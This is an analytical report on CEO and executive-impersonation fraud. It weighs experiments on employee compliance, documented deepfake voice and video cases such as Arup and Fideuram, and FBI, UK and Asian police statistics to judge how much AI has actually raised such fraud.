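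The script in the telephone experiment imitated a common fraud in which callers pretend to be from Microsoft and charge for a useless repair, so the results can be roughly compared with real cases. Bullée and colleagues report that 856 people complained about this fraud to the Dutch Fraud Help Desk in 2014, and 88 of them (10%) had paid. In the first nine months of 2015, 154 of 1,099 had paid (14%). Both shares are well below the 46% of unwarned employees who ran the program in the experiment. But the gap is only suggestive, because complainants are not a random sample of the people called, and these were private individuals at home.

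Agari's figures for real BEC also support this. They show about four to 13 victims per 1,000 probes, whereas a 12% rate would mean 120.

Click rates can still help a company compare two versions of a message, but the version that gets more clicks wouldn't necessarily obtain more money. People may click a link just because it looks interesting, but a payment request has to be convincing even when they question it.

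### Authority, urgency and secrecy

Police and banks usually attribute the success of CEO fraud to the supposed executive's authority, the urgency of the request and the demand for secrecy. All three appear in Chikli's calls. Testing whether any of them causes compliance requires an experiment that includes the feature for some people and omits it for others.

Bullée and colleagues tested the effect of authority in the key experiment. Half of the visitors used it to persuade the employee, and the difference in compliance was not statistically significant. The thesis summary also reports no effect of authority. But the sample was only 118 people, roughly 59 in each half, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten or fifteen percentage points. A stranger who sounds official also has much less power over an employee than the head of the company does.

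The telephone experiment shows that an impostor can succeed without authority when the request is small. Bullée explains in CREST's *Psychological manipulation* that the script relied on reciprocity, the wish to return a favour, because the caller was offering to help.

*Social Engineering and Organisational Dependencies in Phishing Attacks* reports a much larger test, a simulation at a multinational financial company with 56,000 participants and five emails. The emails used three persuasion principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, separately and in combination. Social proof, the suggestion that other people are already doing something, worked best, followed by authority and then scarcity. Because every email used at least one of these principles, the test doesn't show how much authority adds to a plain request. Scarcity is also only a rough substitute for urgency. A limited offer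 and an order to pay before the bank closes both create time pressure, but the order comes from someone who can punish a delay.

Much of the case that invoking authority works comes from accounts of successful attacks. *On the anatomy of social engineering attacks* analyses 74 scenarios from four books by social engineers and finds that the attackers used authority considerably more often than any other persuasion principle. This is good evidence of what attackers prefer, but it can't show that authority works, because failed attacks might use it just as often.

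In the Le Drian case, more than 150 people heard from someone claiming to be a government minister, usually with an urgent and secret request, and most of them refused. Authority, urgency and secrecy may have been necessary to get the three known victims to pay, but they can't explain why those three paid and the others did not, since the others heard much the same story. How well the target knew the minister and whether anyone else had to approve the payment are more plausible explanations.

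None of these experiments varied secrecy, and none isolated urgency in the form that CEO fraudsters use. The case evidence does suggest how secrecy might work. Chikli's prosecutor said the caller flattered the employee as someone chosen for a mission, then isolated them by forbidding them to tell colleagues or family. An employee who obeys will not make the call that would expose the fraud. Secrecy may therefore do less to make people comply than to stop anyone from intervening once they have, in which case an experiment that ends when the employee agrees would miss most of its effect.

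### The human baseline for small and large requests

Human impostors have a high baseline success rate for small requests. Between 40% and 59% of unwarned university staff did what a human caller or visitor asked, and 19% to 29% gave personal information in reply to an email. An AI caller that persuaded 40% of employees to run a program would do no better than the students in Bullée's experiment.

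For a large transfer there are only rough success rates, and they depend heavily on which attempts were recorded.

| Evidence | Successes | Known attempts | Rate | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agari's email fraudsters, up to 2018 | Victims who paid or agreed to pay | Initial emails | 0.4–1.3% | One small set of criminals |
| Fake Le Drian, 2015–16 | 3 people | More than 150 people | About 2% | Some victims may have kept silent |
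| Chikli's calls, 2005–06 | 5 organisations | At least 38 organisations | At most 13% | Covers only targets known to the court |
| French cases from 2010 to 2015 | 710 frauds | About 1,700 frauds and attempts | About 42% | Police rarely hear of attempts that fail early |

The last row comes from Chikli's prosecutor, who counted 710 successful frauds worth €365 million and nearly 1,000 foiled ones. The successful frauds averaged about €514,000, almost eight times the French average for 2025, which suggests that the count missed many smaller cases. Employees who hang up on a suspicious caller also have little reason to tell the police, so the 42% success rate in these counts is far too high for all attempts.

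The rates also use different units. Chikli could call several employees at one company, and a single success among them would count once. The Le Drian figure counts people. Two of them lost everything they sent, while the Aga Khan's banks stopped part of his money. None of the four rates separates attempts that an employee refused from those that a colleague or bank blocked.

None of this evidence shows what share of employees would make a large payment if a human impostor phoned them posing as their chief executive. The 40% from the telephone experiment is twenty times the 2% from the Le Drian case, but the callers, targets and sums also differed. No experiment here changed only the size of the request, so we can't say how much of the gap comes from the money.

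## What happened in the known cases of AI voice and video impersonation?

The best documented cases since 2019 are six successful frauds, three failed attempts, and one campaign in which a victim paid but got most of the money back. The evidence that the criminals used AI is much stronger in some cases than in others.

### Cloned voices on the telephone

In March 2019 the head of a British energy company took a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive of its German parent. According to Trend Micro's *Unusual CEO Fraud via Deepfake Audio Steals US$243,000 From UK Company*, the caller demanded an urgent payment to a supplier in Hungary and promised to reimburse it. The British executive sent about $243,000, which the criminals then transferred to Mexico. They called twice more, but the executive refused to make a second payment because the reimbursement had not arrived and the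 last call came from an Austrian number.

The claim that software produced the voice comes from the company's insurer, Euler Hermes. Its fraud specialist told the *Wall Street Journal* that the victim had recognised the German executive's slight accent and the melody of his voice. The specialist had tried a commercial cloning product on his own voice and found the result realistic. This evidence makes cloning plausible, but a good human mimic could also have convinced the victim.

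In a much larger fraud in January 2020, a branch manager in Hong Kong took a call from someone whose voice he or she recognised as that of a director of the parent company. The caller said an acquisition required transfers of about $35 million. Emails from the supposed director and a supposed lawyer seemed to confirm the deal, and the manager sent the money. The case became public in 2021, when *Forbes* found a request from investigators in the United Arab Emirates for American help in tracing some of the money. The investigators attributed the call to "deep voice" technology but gave little detail about how they established this.

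The largest fraud against a single company came in February 2026. Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, received a WhatsApp message in the name of Carlo Messina, chief executive of its parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) reports that the message asked for urgent transfers for an international deal and hinted at technical problems that kept Intesa from acting itself. Molesini then took a call from someone claiming to be Paolo Nastasi, head of the law firm A&O Shearman in Italy. Molesini knew Nastasi personally and thought he recognised the voice. Emails that seemed to come from the firm gave the account details, and Fideuram's finance director sent about €95 million on Molesini's instructions.

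Fideuram's internal controls raised the alarm only after the money had left. A Chinese bank then blocked and returned more than €40 million, and prosecutors traced another €13 million to Portugal, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026). At least €36 million was still missing in September, already converted into cryptocurrency. La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* puts the loss at €39.5 million.

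La Stampa also names Banca Ifis and a small cooperative bank as victims of similar frauds. Il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026) reports two further cases, of €24 million and €2 million, and one suspect under investigation.

### Synthetic executives on video

The Arup fraud began when an employee in Hong Kong received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the company's finance chief in Britain. The employee suspected phishing. But according to Il Post, a fake version of the finance chief then confirmed the request on a video call with other fake colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, about $25 million, and discovered the fraud after contacting head office.

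Hong Kong police said the criminals had probably downloaded public footage of the real executives and used AI to add fake voices. Arup later confirmed that the criminals had used fake voices and images. Police described the meeting as pre-recorded, with no real conversation between the employee and the people on screen, so the case doesn't show that criminals could hold a live conversation using several synthetic faces in early 2024.

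Singapore police described a similar fraud in March 2025. Someone posing as a multinational's chief financial officer contacted its finance director on WhatsApp and arranged a Zoom meeting about a restructuring. The chief executive and other participants were deepfakes. The finance director sent about $499,000, then became suspicious when the criminals asked for another $1.4 million. Because the bank and police were alerted quickly, the authorities in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered the full amount.

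In November 2026 American prosecutors announced a much bigger case, charging Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit over a scheme that allegedly took about $129 million from companies between July 2024 and February 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that police arrested the men in Spain and Britain and that extradition requests are pending. Heaton's *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (2026) reports that Sheetrit's lawyers deny the charges.

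According to the indictment, the group used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice, and sometimes image, on calls to an employee. The fake executive mentioned a confidential deal and referred the employee to a lawyer at a large international firm. The fake lawyer then gave the payment instructions. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) lists six of the victims, whose losses range from about $2.7 million at a bank in Rhode Island to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company.

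In October 2024, a group used a synthetic voice and several ordinary tools to try to steal about $2.85 million from a New York investment bank. Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* describes an email in the chief executive's name, sent through an electronic signature service, with a nondisclosure agreement and the name of an outside lawyer to call. An employee authorised a payment, but the bank's back office stopped it. In the loss chain, this attempt succeeded at compliance and failed at clearing.

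### Attempts that failed or paid little

In July 2024 a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages about a secret acquisition, apparently from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. In a follow-up call, the voice imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent well. The executive noticed slightly mechanical intonation and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. Bloomberg reported the exchange, citing people familiar with it.

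The advertising group WPP disclosed an attempted fraud in May 2024. Criminals set up a WhatsApp account with a photograph of its chief executive, Mark Read, and used it to arrange a Microsoft Teams meeting with the head of one of the group's agencies. In the meeting, they played a cloned voice and YouTube footage of another executive, while someone posing as Read stayed off camera and typed in the chat window. They tried to obtain money and personal details by asking the agency head to set up a new business. The attempt failed, which Read credited to staff vigilance.

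In June 2025, someone impersonated the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio. According to a State Department cable, the impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress on the messaging app Signal, and left AI-generated voicemails for at least two of them. The cable suggests that the impostor wanted access to information or accounts, so money was apparently not the aim. Officials said the attempts had failed.

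In Italy in early 2025, callers posing as the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, or his staff asked wealthy business people for money to free hostages in the Middle East. One of them, Massimo Moratti, former president of the football club Inter, paid about €1 million. Il Giornale reports that prosecutors later returned almost all of it. The callers' story closely resembles the one the fake Le Drian gang told ten years earlier.

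| Case | Reportedly synthetic | Evidence of AI | Other channels | Request and result | Check that worked or failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK energy firm, 2019 | Parent company chief's voice | Insurer's opinion | None reported | Pay a supplier; $243,000 lost | No call back to the parent; unpaid reimbursement exposed the fraud |
| Hong Kong branch, 2020 | Director's voice | Investigators' statement in a legal request | Emails from director and lawyer | Fund an acquisition; about $35 million sent | No independent confirmation reported |
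| Arup, 2024 | Several colleagues on video | Police and company | Messages, emails | Make secret transfers; about $25 million lost | Employee contacted head office too late |
| WPP, 2024 | An executive's voice | Company | WhatsApp, Teams chat, real footage | Set up a business; nothing lost | Staff became suspicious |
| Ferrari, 2024 | Chief executive's voice | Target's impression, through the press | WhatsApp | Help with a secret deal; nothing lost | Personal question |
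| US indictment, 2024–26 | Executives' voices and images, lawyers' voices | Prosecutors' allegation | Email, e-signature service | Pay for a secret deal; about $129 million taken | Back office stopped one payment |
| Fake Crosetto, 2025 | Minister's voice | Press reports | Calls from supposed staff | Pay a ransom; about €1 million sent, most returned | Moratti's payment left before the fraud came to light |
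| Singapore, 2025 | Chief executive and others on video | Police | WhatsApp | Fund a restructuring; $499,000 sent, all recovered | Second request caused suspicion |
| Fake Rubio, 2025 | Voicemails and text | State Department | Signal | Probably give access; no known success | Not reported |
| Fideuram, 2026 | Lawyer's voice | Press account of the investigation | WhatsApp, email | Fund a foreign deal; €95 million sent, at least €36 million missing | Internal controls acted after payment |

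### How strong the evidence of AI is

The strongest evidence that AI was used comes from the video cases. A meeting in which several recognisable colleagues appear to say things they never said is hard to fake without AI, and police attributed the Arup and Singapore meetings to AI. WPP could distinguish the cloned voice from the YouTube footage. A single face on a poor connection would be weaker evidence, since a mask was enough to impersonate Le Drian.

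Voice cases usually rest on an inference that someone imitated the voice, because the target recognised it and the real person had made no such call. According to il Giornale, the real Nastasi knew nothing about the Fideuram fraud. That rules out a genuine call but doesn't show whether the voice came from software or a human mimic. *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) traces the account of the fraud to a seizure decree from a Milan court, which makes the sequence of events more reliable. But the published accounts don't describe a test of a recording or the discovery of cloning software.

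The American case could eventually produce better evidence, because a trial would test the investigators' findings. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) points out that prosecutors have not yet named the software or explained how the imitation worked.

The evidence for AI use is weakest in the fake Crosetto case. Many reports called the voice a clone, but il Giornale does not mention AI when discussing it and presents the cloned voice at Fideuram as a step beyond such earlier frauds.

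Several of the sources for these cases also have reasons to emphasise AI. An employee who sent money looks less careless if the caller was a perfect copy of the boss than if it was a stranger with a similar accent. Trend Micro sells software that detects forged emails, and a prosecutor gets more attention for a new kind of crime than for an old one. Their accounts may still be true, but those that explain how someone identified the fake deserve more weight.

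### Would the criminals have succeeded without AI?

The best evidence that AI made a difference comes from Arup, where the employee doubted the written message and paid only after the video conference. A written message alone would probably have failed, but an audio conference with human actors might also have reassured the employee. In 2018 the Indian subsidiary of the engineering group Maire Tecnimont lost about $18.6 million after a series of conference calls about a secret acquisition in China. India's *Economic Times* reported that several people played the group's chief executive, a Swiss lawyer and other executives on those calls, and it didn't mention AI.

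A cloned voice probably also helped at Fideuram, because Molesini knew the lawyer, Nastasi. An impostor had to sound like him, and skilled mimics are scarce. The criminals could have invented a lawyer whom Molesini had never met, but he might then have asked more questions. The fake Messina made the request itself by WhatsApp, which required no synthetic media. The Pathé directors sent €19.2 million on the basis of emails alone, so the call may not have been necessary.

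A human mimic could plausibly have carried out the 2019 fraud. The caller had to imitate one man's accent and manner in a few short conversations, and the sum was smaller than the one Chikli obtained by telephone from a single bank branch in 2005. The $35 million fraud is harder to judge. The manager recognised the director's voice, but the emails also supported the story. A hacked or imitated email account might have been enough, as it was at FACC, though possibly not for so large an amount.

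In the American case, the fake lawyers had the least need for AI. Brinsa reports that the group generally used the names of real lawyers at large firms, but most employees would not have known how those lawyers sounded. Prosecutors say that Soall mainly played British lawyers himself and kept a handwritten script called "Lawyer Call", which included an answer for employees who asked whether anyone else had signed a nondisclosure agreement. The script discouraged employees from consulting a colleague, which a more convincing voice alone could not have done.

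The fake chief executives differ because an accountant may well know the real one's voice. Over 20 months, the group would have had to imitate executives at many companies. One human mimic could hardly have done that, but cloning software needs only a recording of each person. AI may therefore have helped mainly by letting the group attempt convincing impersonations of more people. But Chikli approached at least 38 organisations without cloning, and many of his targets complied, so it is uncertain how often the resemblance to the real voice mattered.

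Among the failed attempts, anyone could have typed the Signal messages sent in Rubio's name, and the person posing as Mark Read at WPP relied on typed chat. In the Ferrari case, the imitation was apparently good, but the caller didn't know what Vigna had recently discussed with the executive. Mentzelopoulos had identified the fake Le Drian as an impostor in a similar way, but only after she had paid.

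### Why these cases cannot give a success rate

In these cases, people with authority over large sums paid after hearing or seeing what police, prosecutors or insurers believe was an AI imitation. Individual victims' total payments ranged from $243,000 to €95 million, and even the smallest was more than six times the average British CEO fraud loss in 2025. But human impostors have also taken very large sums. The Franco-Israeli gang took almost €38 million from the Paris developer, apparently without AI, which is about the same as the amount still missing at Fideuram.

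Criminals obtained a payment in seven of the ten cases in the table. That share depends on which cases became public, so it is not a reliable estimate of how often attempts succeed. Suppose criminals made 10,000 attempts and 100 succeeded. If the press reported seven of the successes and three of the failures, the published cases would show a 70% success rate, although the true rate was 1%.

Cases are more likely to become public when the loss is large. A company that loses $30,000 to a cloned voice may tell only its bank. Novelty also matters, which is why a loss of $243,000 made international news in 2019, though a similar loss today probably would not. The failed attempts in the table involved a famous carmaker, the head of a global advertising group and an American secretary of state. A failed attempt usually goes unreported when it ends with an accounts clerk hanging up on a suspicious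 caller.

Even very large frauds can stay hidden. Police described the Arup case in February 2024, but the company didn't confirm that it was the victim until May. The Fideuram fraud became public seven months after the payments, when *Corriere della Sera* reported on the investigation. Molesini had resigned in March, officially for personal reasons. In the American case, prosecutors itemise six losses that add up to about $31.9 million, by Bot Mutiny's calculation. The other three-quarters or so of the alleged total was lost by victims the prosecutors have not described.

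Public cases can also understate or overstate how often criminals use AI. An employee who never learns that a voice was synthetic will report an ordinary telephone fraud, while one who has heard about deepfakes may suspect a voice clone when the caller was a person imitating the voice.

The American case comes closest to showing how many attempts were made. The indictment alleges that the group targeted thousands of companies, according to CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*. The six itemised victims lost an average of about $5.3 million each. If the others lost similar amounts, the $129 million total would mean about 24 victims. That would be 1.2% of the companies targeted if there were 2,000, or 0.3% if there were 9,000.

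Those percentages are close to Agari's 0.4 to 1.3 victims per 100 probes for ordinary email fraud, but they don't show that the cloned voices added nothing. "Thousands" is too vague for a reliable calculation, and the itemised losses may not be typical. More importantly, a company may count as a target if one employee received an email and ignored it. Most targets may never have heard a cloned voice, so the success rate among employees who took the call could be far higher. Prosecutors have not published the number of those calls, which is needed to calculate that rate.

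## How much recorded executive fraud involves AI?

Of the 24,768 business email compromise (BEC) complaints that the FBI received in 2025, 135 (0.5%) referred to AI. Losses in those complaints totaled $30.3 million, or 1.0% of the $3.047 billion lost to BEC. According to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, this was the first time in 25 years of annual reports that the FBI counted AI-related complaints separately, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

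### What the FBI's tag measures

The FBI tags a complaint as AI-related if it refers to AI. The tag therefore depends largely on what the victim noticed or suspected, rightly or wrongly. An accountant who paid because of an email written by a language model has no reason to mention AI.

The mean loss was about $224,000 for the 135 tagged complaints and $123,000 for BEC as a whole. The tagged complaints are too few to show that AI helps criminals steal more, because a single loss of about $13.8 million would account for the entire gap. The largest loss that American prosecutors itemised in their November 2026 indictment was close to that, at $11.6 million.

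The tagged complaints are also a selected group. A company that has lost $2 million will probably investigate the fraud and may conclude that the voice was cloned, while one that has lost $5,000 may only fill in the form. Large losses would then carry the tag more often even if AI had no effect on the amount stolen. Criminals may also save their most elaborate impersonations for companies that can make large payments, and the choice of target could then explain the difference in losses.

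AI appears much more often in complaints about investment fraud than in those about business email compromise (BEC). The FBI tagged 4,356 investment fraud complaints, or 6.0%, as involving AI, with losses of $632 million out of $8.65 billion. Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the $893 million in AI-tagged losses across all crimes and BEC for only 3%, so that total is a poor measure of losses to fake executives. Part of the difference may be that victims of investment fraud have more reason to mention AI. A fake celebrity endorsement on social media is easy to recognise as AI afterwards. Some schemes may also advertise an AI trading system, which would put the term in the complaint whether or not the criminals used any AI.

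The count of 135 may also miss some executive frauds that the FBI tagged as involving AI. The FBI's 26 crime types cover only about 13,500 of the 22,364 AI-tagged complaints. The other 8,900 or so, with about $95 million in losses, aren't listed under any type. Their mean loss was less than $11,000, which means few of them can have resembled a typical BEC case.

### How many cases the tag could miss

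If every tagged complaint really involved AI, the true share follows from a simple division:

**true share = tagged share ÷ share of AI-assisted cases that carry the tag**

Nobody knows the second number, but the table shows how much depends on it.

| AI-assisted cases that carry the tag | Implied AI-assisted complaints | Share of all BEC complaints |
|---|---|---|
| All | 135 | 0.5% |
| One in 5 | 675 | 2.7% |
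| One in 20 | 2,700 | 10.9% |
| One in 100 | 13,500 | 54.5% |

These figures are too high if some complaints were wrongly tagged as involving AI. If a fifth of the tagged complaints involved no AI, the estimate for one in 20 would fall from 10.9% to 8.7%.

The tagging rate probably differs by type of AI. Someone who recognised the chief executive's voice, and later learns that the chief executive never called, has a strong reason to suspect a clone. A false email gives no similar clue, because a person could have written it. A tagging rate of one AI-assisted case in 100 is plausible for text but seems low for cloned voices. The FBI's count is therefore consistent with language models drafting a large share of BEC emails while voice and video cloning remained uncommon.

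The FBI argues that many victims don't realise AI may be involved, citing the gap between the $632 million in AI-tagged investment losses and the total of more than $8 billion. The conclusion is reasonable, but the gap is poor evidence for it, because it would be the same if victims noticed every use of AI and most investment scams used none.

The American indictment gives better evidence that the tag misses cases. The alleged losses total $129 million over 20 months, or about $77 million a year, which is more than twice the AI-tagged BEC losses for 2025. Some victims were outside the United States, and some losses fell in 2024 or 2026, so not all of the money belongs in the FBI's 2025 figures. But if the allegations are correct, many victims probably filed no complaint or filed one without mentioning AI.

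### What police forces have counted

Hong Kong police have kept separate statistics on deepfake fraud since 2023. By the end of May 2024 they had recorded three cases, according to *LCQ9*, a written government reply to a legislator. In the first, a gang allegedly used a face-swapping program to apply for online loans, in a fraud involving HK$200,000. The second was the Arup fraud. In the third, a fake finance chief held a video meeting of almost 30 minutes with an employee of a multinational trading company and ordered a transfer of nearly HK$4 million.

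The two executive frauds, both in 2024, involved about HK$204 million. Lo (2024) reports that Hong Kong police handled 13,097 online fraud reports in the first five months of that year, with losses of HK$2.2 billion. The two cases made up about one in 6,500 of those reports and 9% of the losses. Losses had risen by 37% from a year earlier, and a police insider attributed part of the increase to two deepfake scams. If those scams were these two cases, they accounted for about a third of the increase, nearly all of it from the Arup case.

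The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026) reports 11,565 technology crimes between January and May 2026, none of them a deepfake scam. Email scams were also uncommon, with 38 cases in those five months and 128 in all of 2025. The paper gives no deepfake count for 2025, but The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings* reports that the biggest fraud of that year's first nine months, worth HK$145 million, used a deepfake of someone the victim knew.

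Criminals may have used AI even where police recorded no deepfakes. In its 2024 reply the government described deepfakes as synthetic images, so a cloned voice on an ordinary phone call may not count, and an email written by a language model almost certainly doesn't. Police also don't record AI use consistently across crimes. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ11*, a reply from July 2026, explains that they keep no AI breakdown for blackmail because AI is a tool and not a category of crime. But the deepfake count should include video meetings with a synthetic executive. If such meetings had become a routine way of defrauding companies in Hong Kong, five months without a recorded case would be surprising.

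Singapore doesn't publish a count of executive fraud cases involving AI. In April 2024 a minister told parliament that police were not tracking voice-cloning scams and that the number of complainants alleging them was "not high", according to the Leader of the Opposition's *Trend in Number of Artificial Intelligence Voice-Cloning Scams* (2024). Police were still not tracking AI impersonation in July 2026. The Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Reports and enforcement actions involving AI-generated deepfake content impersonating public figures* (2026) explains that identifying AI content usually takes a detailed forensic examination, which may be unnecessary for the investigation and may be inconclusive. The same difficulty probably applies elsewhere, since detectives can trace a stolen payment without finding out whether software produced the voice that requested it.

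### Fewer British cases as cloning became cheap

Even if direct counts miss most uses of AI, a large effect on executive fraud could appear as a rise in total cases or losses since the early 2020s, when voice cloning became cheap and easy to use.

| Year | UK CEO fraud cases | UK CEO fraud losses | US BEC complaints | US BEC losses | US government impersonation losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 411 | £11.6 million | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $394 million |
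| 2024 | 277 | £11.9 million | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $406 million |
| 2025 | 197 | £5.6 million | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $798 million |

UK Finance recorded 461 cases of CEO fraud in 2021 and 57% fewer in 2025. It attributes the latest fall in losses to fraud prevention and customer education. Whatever caused the decline, cheap AI cloning did not produce a visible increase in successful CEO fraud against British bank customers.

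But the fall doesn't show that AI had no effect. Without AI, the number of cases might have fallen further, say to 150, in which case AI would be responsible for 47 of the 197. The series also leaves out failed attempts, which could have risen while successes fell. The fraud-detection company BioCatch reports a 62% increase in scam attempts at nine British financial institutions in 2025, but that figure covers all kinds of scams, and BioCatch doesn't say how many involved AI.

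Some cases may also be misclassified. UK Finance describes CEO fraud as a crime committed by email, so a bank might put a phone call that used a cloned voice in a different category. This probably isn't hiding a large rise, because the combined total for CEO fraud, payment redirection and the two other types of impersonation scam on business accounts fell from 3,942 cases in 2021 to 2,564 in 2025.

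Frauds missing from UK Finance's data are a larger gap. The figures exclude payments from foreign offices, such as the Arup money sent from Hong Kong. The British financial technology company in the American indictment lost roughly £9 million. That exceeds UK Finance's CEO fraud total for 2025, so the loss must have occurred in another year, been paid from an account outside the data, or been recorded in a different category.

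### Displacement to other scams

As impersonation scams declined in Britain, other types grew. Cases in which criminals posed as police officers or bank staff fell from 29,406 in 2021 to 6,016 in 2025. Over the same period, purchase scams rose from 99,733 to 175,809 and romance scams from 3,270 to 6,335. Investment scam losses rose 40% in 2025, to £221.5 million. All three types reached record highs for both cases and losses.

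AI could have contributed to this shift. Romance and investment scams often require weeks of conversation, and a language model lets one fraudster hold many conversations at once. CEO fraud may need only a few messages, so automation saves less work. If AI made the longer scams more profitable, some criminals may have switched to them from CEO fraud. AI would then have reduced executive fraud while increasing fraud overall. The high share of AI tags in American investment complaints fits this explanation.

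However, the totals don't show whether individual criminals moved from one scam to another. About 98% of British investment scam cases in 2025 involved personal accounts, while CEO fraud mostly affects businesses, so the gangs behind the two crimes may have little in common.

### Why the American totals reveal little about AI

American BEC losses rose by only 3% between 2023 and 2025, while losses from all internet crime reported to the FBI rose by about two-thirds. The mean BEC loss fell from about $137,000 to $123,000. Neither figure is evidence that AI has made BEC much more lucrative, but BEC covers so many kinds of fraud that AI could easily have increased losses from executive impersonation without noticeably changing the total. Between 2023 and 2024 alone, BEC losses fell by $177 million, almost six times the AI-tagged amount for 2025.

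Losses then rose by $276 million in 2025, and complainants aged 60 or over accounted for $183 million of the increase. Part of the increase probably came from private victims such as home buyers, whose losses are not executive fraud.

Government impersonation rose much faster, from 17,367 complaints in 2024 to 32,424 in 2025, while losses almost doubled. The crime resembles CEO fraud because the impostor uses someone else's authority. SOCRadar, a cybersecurity company, writes that AI "likely played a role" in making these scams more believable. But the FBI tagged only 260 of the complaints as involving AI, with $7.1 million in losses. Even if none of those 260 would have happened without AI, they would explain less than 2% of the increase. For AI to explain all of it, only about one in 58 victims of AI-assisted scams could have mentioned AI. That is possible, since victims often can't tell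 whether AI was used, but the increase itself is not evidence for it.

### A rise in Singapore

BEC has recently risen in Singapore, while CEO fraud has fallen in Britain. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Singapore's BEC cases rose from 156 to 262 and losses from S$19.5 million to S$57.3 million. A general rise in fraud or reporting doesn't explain the increase, because scams as a whole fell by 14% over the same period, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). BEC losses had fallen in 2025, according to the force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026).

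The police list "digital manipulation" among the methods BEC criminals use, but don't count how often it occurs. They also describe in detail two common versions of the fraud, neither of which requires AI. In one, a supplier appears to change its bank details, and in the other, a fake boss emails an employee asking them to buy gift cards.

A few large thefts could also account for much of the S$37.8 million increase. One loss the size of Arup's, about S$33 million, would make up most of it. The 106 additional cases are a stronger sign that something changed, because a few large thefts would not explain them. The police don't publish a breakdown of those cases by email, telephone and video, which would show whether voice or video impersonation could be responsible.

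### Where the alarming numbers come from

Companies and news reports often cite much larger numbers for AI fraud. One of the most repeated is Deloitte's forecast that generative AI could push American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. The 2023 figure is close to the $12.5 billion that the FBI recorded for all internet crime that year, so both of Deloitte's figures are totals for fraud in general, with or without AI.

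Others often drop that distinction when they repeat the forecast. Auto Finance News describes both figures as losses "tied to gen AI", as if AI were involved in nearly all the internet crime that Americans reported in 2023. Quartz presents them as American banking losses, although the FBI's data come from complaints by individuals and businesses.

According to Deloitte's brief description of its method, its staff scored each of the FBI's 26 fraud types for generative AI risk, then assigned growth rates under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios. The scores and growth rates were expert judgements, and the forecast doesn't measure how much fraud involved AI. Deloitte also sells advice to banks on fraud and risk.

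The overall forecast has been fairly accurate so far. At Deloitte's growth rate of 32% a year, losses would have reached about $21.4 billion in 2025, and the FBI recorded $20.9 billion. But this doesn't confirm that AI caused the growth. Investment fraud accounted for about half of the increase since 2023, while all AI-tagged losses equal only about 11% of that increase.

Deloitte's figure for email fraud looks much less likely. In its aggressive scenario, AI-enabled email fraud would cost $11.5 billion by 2027. If that is an annual figure, total BEC losses would have to almost double in 2026 and again in 2027 just to reach it. The forecasts also depend heavily on the choice of data. In another forecast, based on complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission, Deloitte expects authorised push payment fraud to grow from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028, or about 16% a year, half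 the rate in the AI forecast.

A second popular figure is that deepfake incidents in financial technology rose by 700% in 2023. ID Tech Wire repeats it as fact without giving a source. Deloitte attributes it to an unnamed report and cites a *Wall Street Journal* article, but doesn't say who counted the incidents or how many there were. Readers can infer little about scale without a starting number, since a rise from one incident to eight is also 700%. The figure also covers only one industry, and Deloitte doesn't make clear whether an incident means a stolen payment or a failed attempt to open an account.

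The Hong Kong legislator made a similar claim in the 2024 question, citing an unnamed study that had reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the city between the first quarters of 2023 and 2024. Police recorded no such cases in the first quarter of 2023 and one in the first quarter of 2024. The legislator also mentioned deepfake identity fraud in financial technology, so the study may have counted incidents that rarely reach the police, such as attempts to fool online identity checks. If so, both counts could be correct, but the tenfold rise would not measure how often a fake executive persuades an employee to pay.

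## Does a cloned voice or face make people more likely to comply?

Fraud statistics can't show whether a fake executive with a cloned voice persuades more employees than an ordinary impostor, but an experiment could. Some employees would receive a payment request in their own chief executive's cloned voice, and others would receive the same request from a human mimic, from a stranger or by email. There is no known experiment of this kind. Researchers have instead tested whether people recognise synthetic voices and whether they give information to automated callers. A few have also compared synthetic voices with human ones.

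### How well people recognise a cloned voice

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people in the United States with a commercial product from ElevenLabs. In one test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. They didn't know that some clips were synthetic. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same person" in 83.3% of trials. The median was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11.1% for real clips of two speakers with similar voices.

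In the other test, 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and classified it as real or AI-generated. Half the clips were AI-generated, and random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. On average, the listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real recordings, but about a fifth of them scored 50% or lower on the clones.

The 50% level means less in the test with pairs, because a clone is supposed to sound like the original speaker, and a listener who hears the two as one person has not guessed badly. The results for real voices are a better comparison. A clone was far closer to the speaker than a similar-sounding stranger was, though not quite as close as another recording of the speaker. A good human mimic would presumably also score above 11.1%, but the study didn't include one.

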